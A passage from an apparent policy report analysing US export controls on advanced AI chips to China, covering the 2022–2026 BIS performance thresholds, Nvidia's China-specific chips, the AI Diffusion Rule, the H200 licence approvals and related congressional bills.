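The October 2022 rule restricted both computing and chipmaking. The equipment controls took effect immediately. The limits on work by Americans followed on 12 October, and the chip and supercomputer controls on 21 October.

BIS required licences for advanced AI chips going to China and also restricted Chinese companies that design chips and have them made abroad. A company headquartered in China now needed a licence to export the technology for making such a chip if that technology was the direct product of software subject to US export law. BIS cited earlier cases in which Chinese-designed chips had ended up in military use.

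The supercomputer control depends on how a product will be used. An ordinary chip that needs no licence for an office computer in China can need one if the buyer intends it for a supercomputer. BIS also extended its authority over foreign-made goods going to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Four had been listed since 2015 for involvement with supercomputers that US officials believed China used in nuclear weapons work.

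For chipmaking, BIS put specified machines on the control list, chiefly tools that deposit thin layers of metal. It added an end-use control that covers a much wider range of American goods when they are going to an advanced Chinese factory. A factory counts as advanced if it makes any of the following:

- logic chips, which do calculations, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those sizes
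- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below
- NAND, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more

The presumption of denial does not apply to Chinese sites owned by companies headquartered in the United States or a listed friendly country. Officials review those applications case by case. BIS also issued a temporary licence covering some manufacturing in China when the goods are for use elsewhere. Both measures resemble the earlier suggestions to spare foreign-owned factories.

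The restriction on "US persons" applies to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and to anyone in the United States. They need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when the equipment is foreign and falls outside US export law. An American engineer could therefore need a licence to service a Dutch machine in an advanced Chinese factory. Earlier controls generally applied only if the person knew that their work contributed to a prohibited use, such as missiles. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry had made this hard to know, so the new control applies even when the person cannot determine the final use.

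The proposals of 2020 and 2021 had included limits on technical help, mainly through controls on exporting know-how. Restricting the people who provide that help is easier to enforce against American companies, and it takes effect as soon as the engineers leave. Fujian Jinhua's experience in 2018 had shown how much a new factory could depend on these engineers.

Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a law-firm note, quotes the official purpose as limiting China's "ability to both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips used in military applications." BIS named nuclear and hypersonic weapons, military decision-making and mass surveillance among its concerns. The United States adopted the rule alone and without prior public comment. BIS said it would replace the chip controls with multilateral controls if an international export-control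 group adopted them.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan tightened their own export rules. From 23 July, Japan required licences for 23 more types of chipmaking equipment, including some used in lithography, etching and cleaning. The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September and covered ASML's more advanced immersion machines and some deposition tools. Neither government named China in its rules or announced a presumption of denial.

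NSCAI warned in 2021 that many U.S. allies had no legal power to impose export controls by themselves and left decisions to multilateral bodies. The most important of these, the Wassenaar Arrangement, requires consensus among its 42 member countries, which include Russia. In *U.S. Allies' Export Controls*, Allen and Goldston (2025) were still examining allies' legal powers and the challenge of aligning them with American requirements.

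The allied controls also left older immersion machines available to much of the Chinese industry. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP's report on toolmakers' sales to China, found that advanced DUV equipment was off limits only to particular Chinese companies. In 2024, the year after the Dutch rules took effect, ASML sold more than half of its immersion machines to China. The United States had been similarly lenient with SMIC. BIS put the company on the Entity List in 2020 but adopted a permissive licensing policy and kept approving equipment.

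| | Item controlled | Cut-off | Licensing policy | Allied participation | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Flynn, 2020 | Equipment, above all lithography; chips only for military and surveillance users | 45 nm | Presumption of denial for equipment | Joint controls with Japan and the Netherlands | Keep China dependent on imported chips |
| Khan, 2021 | Equipment, materials and some software; chips for dangerous uses | Options from 45 to 5 nm; 28 or 16 judged more sustainable | Presumption of denial for Chinese factories | All producing countries | Dependence on imports, and secure supply for the democracies |
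| NSCAI, 2021 | EUV and immersion lithography; AI chips for human-rights abuses | 16 nm for immersion machines | Presumption of denial for equipment; certificates and reports for AI chips | Joint controls with Japan and the Netherlands | Stay two generations ahead |
| US rule, October 2022 | AI chips, supercomputer parts, equipment and work by US persons | Performance limits for chips; 16 or 14 nm for logic factories, with separate limits for memory | Mostly presumption of denial; case by case for friendly foreign owners | None at first | Limit military and surveillance uses |
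| Dutch and Japanese rules, 2023 | Advanced immersion lithography and other equipment | Technical limits for each type of machine | Licence required, with no announced presumption of denial | Separate national rules | Prevent military use |

### Why withhold the chips as well

BIS departed from the proposals mainly by denying advanced AI chips to China as a whole. Under Khan and Flynn's plan, a Chinese internet company could have bought the best AI chips. After October 2022, it needed a licence that BIS would refuse by default.

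Khan had given an economic reason for treating chips and equipment differently. If China cannot build a chip factory, the world still needs the chips, so another country builds the factory and the toolmaker sells the same machines there. A chip designer that loses a Chinese customer cannot recover the sale this way, because the customer's demand stays in China. Khan put private Chinese spending on American and allied chips in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year, many times the roughly $15 billion in Chinese state subsidies to the country's chip industry. A broad ban on chip sales would redirect some of that private spending to Chinese suppliers.

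This is a strong argument against banning chips in general, but the October rule affected a much smaller market. Phones, cars and most computers do not contain high-end AI chips, so most of the trade behind Khan's figure could continue. The restricted market was still commercially important to Nvidia and to any Chinese company hoping to replace it, and even a small protected market could be enough to support a domestic rival.

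The best argument for withholding chips is that it takes effect sooner than withholding equipment. Equipment controls limit what China can make in the future, and machines it has already imported can run for years. A developer with enough AI chips can train a model in a few months. If the United States had waited for equipment controls to work before restricting chips, Chinese developers could have built large clusters with American hardware in the meantime.

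Separating civilian buyers from military ones is also very difficult, as the National University of Defense Technology's shell companies showed. BIS justified the limits on US persons by arguing that civilian and military industry were merging, but the argument applies equally to chips. A rule for every Chinese buyer avoids the problem, but it also blocks hospitals and online shops in order to stop weapons laboratories, which is the unnecessary economic harm Khan had wanted to avoid.

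Khan and Flynn's objection is strongest on timing. They had warned against restricting chips before equipment controls limited what Chinese factories could make. The October rule restricted chips within two weeks, but immersion lithography machines, the equipment Khan and Flynn most wanted to withhold, remained largely available. Chinese factories gained customers who could no longer buy abroad, and the factories could still import many of the machines they needed to make chips for those customers.

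China's government was already pursuing self-sufficiency, but private companies had good reasons to prefer Nvidia's chips and would have had little interest in helping a local supplier improve. The protected market changed the companies' incentives even if official policy stayed the same.

The lithography gap was still open in the summer of 2026. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that China had several hundred DUV machines and could almost certainly use them to make millions of high-end processors that year. It called for a countrywide presumption of denial and for restrictions on servicing the DUV machines already in China. Khan and Flynn had proposed a presumption of denial in 2020, and their forecast that factories would close assumed that Chinese firms would lose the equipment makers' repair services.

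## Drawing the line between permitted and restricted chips

The proposals of 2020 and 2021 would have restricted AI chips mainly according to who was buying them and for what purpose. BIS restricted them for every buyer in China, so it needed a definition that would separate AI chips from other processors, such as those in games consoles. It based the definition on limits for a few figures on a chip's data sheet. Nvidia designed three products for China, the A800, H800 and H20, that stayed below those limits.

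### Speed and connections: the limits of October 2022

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met thresholds for both processing speed and data transfer with other chips. BIS calculated the speed figure by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation, and set the threshold at 4,800. The transfer threshold was 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions but excluding traffic with working memory.

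Multiplying by the bit length puts different precisions on one scale, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second when each one uses half as many bits. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give a score of 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different precisions, its highest score counts.

Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip before the H100, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

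312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's processing speed is 4% above the speed limit, and its transfer rate is exactly at the limit of 600 gigabytes a second. BIS seems to have set both limits to cover this chip.

CSIS explained the transfer limit as a way to restrict chips meant for networking in data centres, while China could still buy powerful processors for individual machines. Connection speed matters for training large models because developers divide the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave the processors idle.

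A chip was restricted only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia had to reduce only one figure. The A800 kept the A100's speed on AI arithmetic but had a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similar version of the much faster H100, needed no licence even though its speed score was more than three times the limit. Reducing the transfer rate also did less harm than reducing the speed would have, because engineers can partly make up for slow connections by having chips exchange data while they calculate something else.

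### Total processing performance and performance density

By October 2023 BIS had concluded that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones. Its revised rule dropped the transfer limit altogether, as JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* points out. The speed limit stayed at 4,800, now under the name "total processing performance", or TPP:

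TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets count this as two operations. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

BIS had received complaints that exporters could calculate the old score in more than one way. The 2022 text used the longest bit length of any input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits, so on a literal reading the A100 could have scored 9,984. The later definition, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. It also excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" data,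 where the chip saves time by skipping zeros.

A limit on TPP alone leaves an easy way round, which is to buy more chips of a smaller size. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Suppose a designer splits a 900-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 6,000 into three equal chips. Each has a TPP of only 2,000, well below 4,800, but its density is the same as before:

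2,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 6.7

The 2023 rule restricts chips of that density once their TPP reaches 1,600. It sets two levels of control, and a chip falls under a level if it meets either condition in that level's row.

| Level | One condition | Alternative condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and density from 1.6 to just under 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

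Exporters to China could notify BIS and wait 25 days for an answer, instead of applying for a licence, if they were selling data-centre chips at the lighter level of control or consumer chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. BIS exempted chips below 4,800 that their makers had neither designed nor marketed for data centres. This exemption replaced the transfer limit as the way to keep consumer products out of the controls, but it depends partly on how a company describes its product.

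The new limits covered the A800 and H800 because both had a TPP above 4,800, and their slower connections no longer mattered.

### The H20 and the difference between training and inference

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

148 × 16 = 2,368

This is 1.3% below the 2,400 at which the first condition for lighter control begins. The alternative condition starts at a TPP of 1,600, so the H20 also needed a density below 3.2, which at its speed means a chip larger than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia used the same large piece of silicon as in the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with much of the computing capacity disabled:

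2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

BIS's definition counts the whole area of a modern logic chip, including any part that doesn't work, so disabling circuits reduces the chip's performance density as well as its speed. This wastes expensive silicon, but it meant Nvidia did not have to design a new chip from scratch.

Nvidia kept the features that the 2023 limits did not cover. The H20 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, which is above the abandoned 2022 limit. It can read 4,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100.

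Memory speed matters a great deal in inference because a chip normally has to read all the model's weights to produce each token (a word or part of one). A model with 30 billion 16-bit weights takes up 60 gigabytes, which the H20 can read about 67 times a second and the H100 about 56 times. A single user therefore gets a faster answer from the H20, even though it is slower at arithmetic. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 60 billion in total, so producing 67 tokens a second takes 4 trillion operations a second, less than 3% of the H20's capacity.

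Companies usually handle many requests together, so the chip reads the weights once for all of them, but the arithmetic grows with the number of requests. In this example the H20 runs out of computing capacity at about 37 simultaneous requests, and the H100 at nearly 300. A busy service with short questions would still get far more from an H100. Long documents and conversations favour the H20 again, because the chip must keep separate data in memory for each user and read it back for every token.

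In training, the chip reuses the weights across a large batch of data, so arithmetic is the bottleneck much more often than in inference. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's speed as measured by TPP. BIS had written its limits with large training runs in mind, and the H20 was poor for those but good for much inference. Training and inference also overlap more than BIS assumed, since developers now have models generate huge numbers of answers during training and reinforce the better ones.

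The table gives approximate figures for the fastest version of each chip. The last two columns show whether the published limits covered the chip, regardless of what officials later decided about its sale.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Transfer between chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits | Over the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
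| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

### Limits on memory

In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), explaining in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that advanced AI models need its capacity and bandwidth.

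The control applies to memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack that covers 110 square millimetres and moves 800 gigabytes a second has a density of about 7.3. At that size, only a stack slower than about 220 gigabytes a second would fall below the limit. Any memory over the limit counts as HBM, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the control by changing the format. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the foreign direct product rule extends the control to stacks made outside the United States, which matters because the two largest suppliers are South Korean.

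This limit did not affect the H20 because it applies only to memory on its own. BIS excludes HBM that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, as long as the combined product's main function is processing. A Chinese company designing its own AI chip therefore lost legal access to new HBM, while the published limits still allowed Nvidia to sell a finished chip containing a large amount of it. This makes sense as a way to hinder Chinese chipmakers, but it left a large gap in efforts to limit inference in China.

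### What a foundry can measure

Applying any of these limits requires knowing a chip's specifications. A foundry receives a design file from a customer, who may misdescribe the chip. In January 2025 BIS told foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a restricted data-centre chip, unless they can show otherwise.

An approved or authorised designer can rebut the presumption by certifying the chip's TPP and density. Without that certification, the foundry can estimate the finished product's transistor count by multiplying the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre by the chip's area. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a chip of 250 square millimetres has at most about 25 billion, which is below BIS's limit of 30 billion, so the foundry can clear it. The A100 has about 54 billion transistors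 and the H100 about 80 billion. The foundry or an approved packaging company must confirm the count for the final package, because a customer could otherwise order two small chips and join them later.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, evidently because BIS expected ordinary processors to keep growing. The TPP limits have no scheduled increases.

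### The ceilings of January 2026

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a second, much higher threshold. Chips over the old limits still need a licence for China, but those with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second can qualify for case-by-case review. Chips at or above either limit still face a presumption of denial. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the change in the bureau's announcement by saying that controls should evolve with technology.

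BIS names two chips that fit under the ceilings, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre equipment installer Introl, reports that the H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, both about a quarter below the ceilings. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, within 1% of the ceiling, and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. As with the A100 in 2022, BIS appears to have started from particular products and chosen round numbers to fit them. The change was large, since the H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20.

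The ceiling on memory bandwidth fills a gap in the 2023 limits because memory bandwidth matters for inference. BIS also defined the ceiling to be hard to evade. It covers memory inside and outside the chip's package, and applicants must count every connection to memory either toward the ceiling or in a separate figure for connections with other chips. They must report that separate figure, but it has no ceiling.

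### Ways to deal with design to the limit

With a published limit, a chip designer knows exactly how much performance to remove. The limit may still achieve what the government wanted, since an H20 is much worse for training than an H100. But it is less effective when the designer can reduce the measured figure without losing much of what the buyer needs. Nvidia did this by slowing the A800's connections to other chips and, for buyers interested in inference, by reducing the H20's arithmetic speed.

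One remedy is to use several measures, but how a rule combines them matters as much as how many it uses. In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, so designers could avoid the requirement by staying under either one. If exceeding any one limit is enough, they have to stay under all of them. A separate limit of 3,000 gigabytes a second on memory bandwidth would have covered the H20 in 2023, whatever its TPP. The January 2026 ceilings work this way, since a chip that reaches either one is ineligible for case-by-case review.

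Adding limits also brings more harmless products under control and creates more work for exporters. One commenter on the 2022 rule complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that other companies would either not know whether they were complying or give up legitimate sales to be safe. BIS disagreed, though it simplified the calculation. Extra measures also help only with uses that officials have thought of.

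Limits on quantity can keep a buyer from making up for slower chips by buying more of them, which limits on a single chip's specifications can't do. About 200,000 H20s have the same peak speed as 30,000 H100s. Running that many H20s together would cost far more in electricity and networking, but a well-funded buyer might accept that. Limits on performance density discourage splitting one powerful chip into several small ones, but they don't restrict how many permitted chips a customer buys.

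The January 2026 rule limits the total TPP of a product exported to China to half the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. This discourages versions made only for China, because a product with no American customers has an export allowance of zero. The product must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the applicant must explain any change in specifications since launch.

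However, the cap is relative to the number of chips American customers receive. If they had received a million H200s, half a million could go to China, with as much TPP as 3.3 million H20s. If one developer linked them all and got 40% of their peak speed, which is unlikely, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six days. The cap might keep China behind the United States in its stock of H200s, but it sets no absolute limit on what Chinese developers can train. To set such a limit, a government would have to add up all imported chips, including older models, and know who held them.

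Case-by-case review lets officials consider what a chip can be used for and who wants it, even when its specifications fall just below a line. Reviewers could treat an H20 as an inference chip instead of relying on its TPP. They can also have the manufacturer's performance claims checked. TPP is normally based on the highest figure in the manufacturer's literature, but licences under the 2026 policy require an independent American laboratory to test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

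Case-by-case review is slower than applying a published limit, and it gives officials more room to respond to commercial or diplomatic pressure. BIS could approve an order for H200s one month and refuse an identical order the next. With a published limit, a company can check a planned chip itself before it spends money on the design.

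## Deciding who may buy: from refusal to licensed sales and back

Technical limits determine which chips need a licence, but officials still have to decide who gets one. After October 2022, BIS almost always refused licences to sell advanced chips to China. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US government planned import quotas for most of the world, then dropped them. It also stopped sales of the H20 to China, allowed them again, and then approved sales of a much better chip. Officials gave a reason for each decision, but the reasons were not always consistent with each other.

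### Quotas for most of the world

In 2023 BIS extended its licence requirements to several countries besides China, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Officials worried that Chinese organisations might rent chips abroad or buy them through shell companies. The Emirati technology company G42 got Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, during which it gave up its investments in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and formed a partnership with Microsoft. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, explains that the Biden administration wanted a standard procedure to replace such one-off deals. BIS published the resulting AI Diffusion Rule five days before the change of president.

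The rule divided countries into three groups, which Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) describes as follows.

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Generally unrestricted, unless the buyer's parent company is based outside the group |
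| Middle | About 150, including India, Brazil, Israel and the UAE | Limited, with special permissions for approved companies |
| Bottom | About two dozen under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, as well as Macau | Blocked, as before |

Each country in the middle group had a quota. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), it could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

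790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

The quota therefore allowed about 50,000 H100s per country over three years. Chips below the technical limits, such as the H20, did not count toward it. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s for a single buyer did not count either, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. A government could double its country's quota by reaching an agreement with the United States.

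Companies based in the top group could also apply for blanket permission to build data centres in most countries. A large American cloud company with this permission had to meet security requirements and keep at least half its computing power in the United States. It could put no more than 25% outside the top group and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) states that chips sent to approved companies would not count against the national quota.

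These exceptions could be larger than the quotas. If a cloud company owned a million H100s, 7% would be 70,000, more than the host country's quota. The rule was therefore much stricter on local companies that wanted to own their chips than on countries willing to rent from Amazon or Microsoft. Local companies could seek approval too, but they had to make verifiable security commitments and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights.

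The rule also restricted exports of trained models' weights, but only for unpublished models above a threshold that no existing model had reached.

The Diffusion Rule gave the United States the kind of leverage over the middle group that Khan and Flynn had wanted over China. That leverage would work only while those countries had no other good supplier, and much of the dispute about the rule was about how long that would last. Nvidia and the software company Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, and industry critics warned that it would hand most of the world market to Chinese companies. Brookings predicted that middle-group countries would build supply chains outside American jurisdiction. It also expected each cloud company to concentrate on about three large countries, since three shares of 7% would use up most of the 25% allowance.

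Biden officials replied that China had no chips to spare. Winter-Levy reports that Chinese companies were still smuggling and stockpiling foreign chips for use at home, and that Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre abroad with its own advanced AI chips. This was a good answer for the three years the quotas covered, but a weaker one to Brookings, which was looking about ten years ahead.

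Companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025, and BIS announced earlier that month that it would not enforce it. Industry and American partners had protested. The partners' objections were unsurprising, since the middle group included India and more than half of NATO's members. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), companies then spent a year and a half unsure whether parts of the rule that repeated earlier BIS guidance still applied.

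During that time the Trump administration drafted its own worldwide scheme. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* described the draft as structured like the tiers but more restrictive, with a simpler procedure for shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The rule BIS adopted in November 2026 is narrower. It removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the special permissions for approved companies and the control on model weights, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It restores the earlier list of countries that need licences and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight note a new requirement for the UAE. The rule also restricts renting computing to Chinese companies through data centres abroad.

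### The H20 and the 15% payment

China was in the bottom group, so the argument over quotas did not affect its access to chips. Nvidia had been able to sell the H20 there legally because the chip was below the published limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence anyway. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of H20s ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, the same concern behind BIS's 2022 supercomputer control.

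The government agreed to license the chip again that summer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the United States wanted to sell China enough to get its developers addicted to American technology. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in a deal to secure the licences, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.

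The payment did not reduce the risk officials had cited in April. It also gave the government a financial interest in approving sales, which is awkward for an agency supposed to judge each licence on security grounds.

### The conditions on the H200

In December 2025, after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. BIS changed its licensing policy the following month. The new policy capped exports at half of American sales and required independent tests of each shipment. Financial Express (2026) reports that exports also could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and that Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening. According to The Independent, buyers could not use the chips for military purposes.

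The government's share of the money also rose, to 25%, which it collected as a tariff on H200s entering the United States on their way to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxed the imports instead.

Most of these conditions do little to control what happens to a chip after it reaches China. The volume cap and the supply condition protect American customers, and the tariff raises money. The ban on military use depends heavily on the buyer's assurances, a weakness that NSCAI had conceded in its own proposal for certificates.

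There is some evidence that BIS's checks on buyers were weak. A New York Times investigation found that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers containing them. Some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia said the decision would support American jobs and manufacturing. A group of Democratic senators objected that the chips could aid China's military, improve its cyberattacks and strengthen its economy.

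### What BIS approved and what China received

Licence applications are normally confidential, but Congress can release them. On 19 November 2026, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used that power to publish the records for Nvidia and AMD chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

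The news aggregator HeadTopics reports in *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) that BIS had approved 879,868 of 3,444,160 chips by 11 May 2026, or about 26%. The approvals covered 21 applications, averaging about 42,000 chips each. HeadTopics also claims that BIS refused most of the rest, though some applications may still have been pending.

The approved chips were H200s and AMD's MI325Xs. Even if every one had been an H200, the less powerful of the two, their combined processing performance would have been very large:

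879,868 × 15,832 ≈ 13.9 billion TPP

That is more than 17 times the basic quota the Diffusion Rule would have given India for three years. Indian buyers could have had more through approved cloud companies, so the comparison overstates the difference in access. Still, BIS had approved far more for China, the main target of the controls, less than a year and a half after publishing India's quota.

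The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies and together account for 31% of the approved chips. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review.

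HeadTopics points out that three of the four joined the list only after BIS had approved their chips. The list limits what the Pentagon may buy and does not ban exports. A company's presence on the list is a reason for BIS to look more closely, but does not prove that the chips would go to military work.

At first, the approvals led to very few deliveries. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that the records mark the approved orders as "not shipped". In July, Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. By then the main obstacle seems to have been Beijing, which restricted H200 imports while encouraging technology companies to use Chinese processors.

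Sales picked up later in the year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about 2% of its total revenue. The figure covers all Hopper chips, and Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s and that another 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China.

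The estimate for Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If Nvidia had counted all 600,000 chips in that quarter's revenue, they would have cost only $4,000 each, while chips of this class sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the estimate is too high. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips held there had already reached a restricted destination, even if no mainland company could use them yet.

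On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that interim chief executive Colette Kress did not explain the decision. BIS had not withdrawn the policy that allowed the sales.

### Whether selling chips keeps China dependent

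The Trump administration's case for selling is that China will rely on American technology for longer if it can buy it. A company that buys Nvidia chips writes its software for CUDA instead of for a Chinese rival's chips. The rival loses the sale and the help of engineers who would have found faults in its product and written software for it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used this argument when he lobbied to sell the H200, warning that shutting American companies out would help their Chinese competitors.

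Much of this repeats Khan and Flynn's 2020 argument against a broad chip ban, with more emphasis on software and less on factories. But the newer version leaves out their condition that strict equipment controls limit what China could make for itself. By AEI's estimate, China could make millions of high-end processors in 2026. Selling chips to a country in that position may slow its chipmakers, but it gives the seller much less leverage.

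The events of 2026 raised another difficulty, because Chinese companies can become dependent on foreign chips only if their government allows the purchases. Khan and Flynn assumed that these companies would buy the better foreign product if they could. Beijing's import restrictions protected Chinese chipmakers from Nvidia much as an American export ban would. Supporters of sales can reply that suppliers would not have applied to ship 3.4 million chips without strong demand, and that Beijing would have less need for restrictions if Chinese chips were as good. They are probably right that the companies want foreign chips, but the government can still limit dependence by overruling the companies.

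The case against selling is that advanced chips are what Chinese AI developers most lack. BIS approved 75,000 H200s for Alibaba, according to Hindustan Times. At 40% of their peak speed, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 39 days:

75,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^19) ≈ 3.3 million seconds

Chips keep working for years after the sale. If the United States later cuts China off, Chinese companies lose future chips, spare parts and support, but they keep the chips they have already installed. The United States is therefore giving Chinese companies a lasting benefit in exchange for leverage that shrinks as they find other suppliers.

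The disagreement depends largely on how many good AI chips China can make. If it can make only a few, imported H200s add a great deal to its computing power and do little immediate harm to Chinese chipmakers, which could not have served most of those customers soon anyway. If it can make millions, the H200s add proportionally less, but China no longer depends much on imports. The argument for selling is strongest in between, when Chinese chips are good enough to threaten Nvidia's position but not yet good enough to replace its products.

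The Trump administration never applied the dependence argument to Nvidia's best products. It refused the company's request to sell China Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. Selling only the older generation limits what China gains, but it also leaves customers who want better chips with a reason to support a local supplier. The trade in H200s was too small and too brief to show whether this compromise could work.

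### Congress and the defence bill

Members of Congress from both parties tried to take some of these decisions away from the administration. They usually did this by attaching restrictions to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that has passed every year for half a century.

The GAIN AI Act, championed by Republican Senator Jim Banks, would have required chipmakers to offer AI chips to American companies before selling them to China. The rationale was that if American buyers are already waiting for chips, exports to China make them wait longer. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the bill, with White House support, and Congress dropped it from the defence bill in late 2025. The January 2026 licensing policy included a weaker version of the idea, a condition on American supply.

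The AI Overwatch Act restricts exports more directly. The first House version set two performance thresholds. Chips above the lower one would need a licence, and the government could not license chips above the higher one for China. Congress could also block a licence by passing a joint resolution, as it can with arms sales. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that the committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, opposed it as a limit on the president's freedom to negotiate with China. Darrell Issa, a Republican on the committee, worried that reviewing licences would turn Congress into a regulator.

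The bill would have had less effect on H200 sales than its support might suggest. Mast opposed selling the chip to China, but his bill did not ban such sales, and the committee rejected a Democratic amendment stating that they endangered national security. The bill would have let Congress block a licence by joint resolution, but the president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would normally need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he supports.

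By November 2026 lawmakers had expanded the bill to cover Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. Lau and colleagues describe the revised ban on sales as permanent for the most advanced chips, but the journalist Maggie Eastland reports that it would block Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

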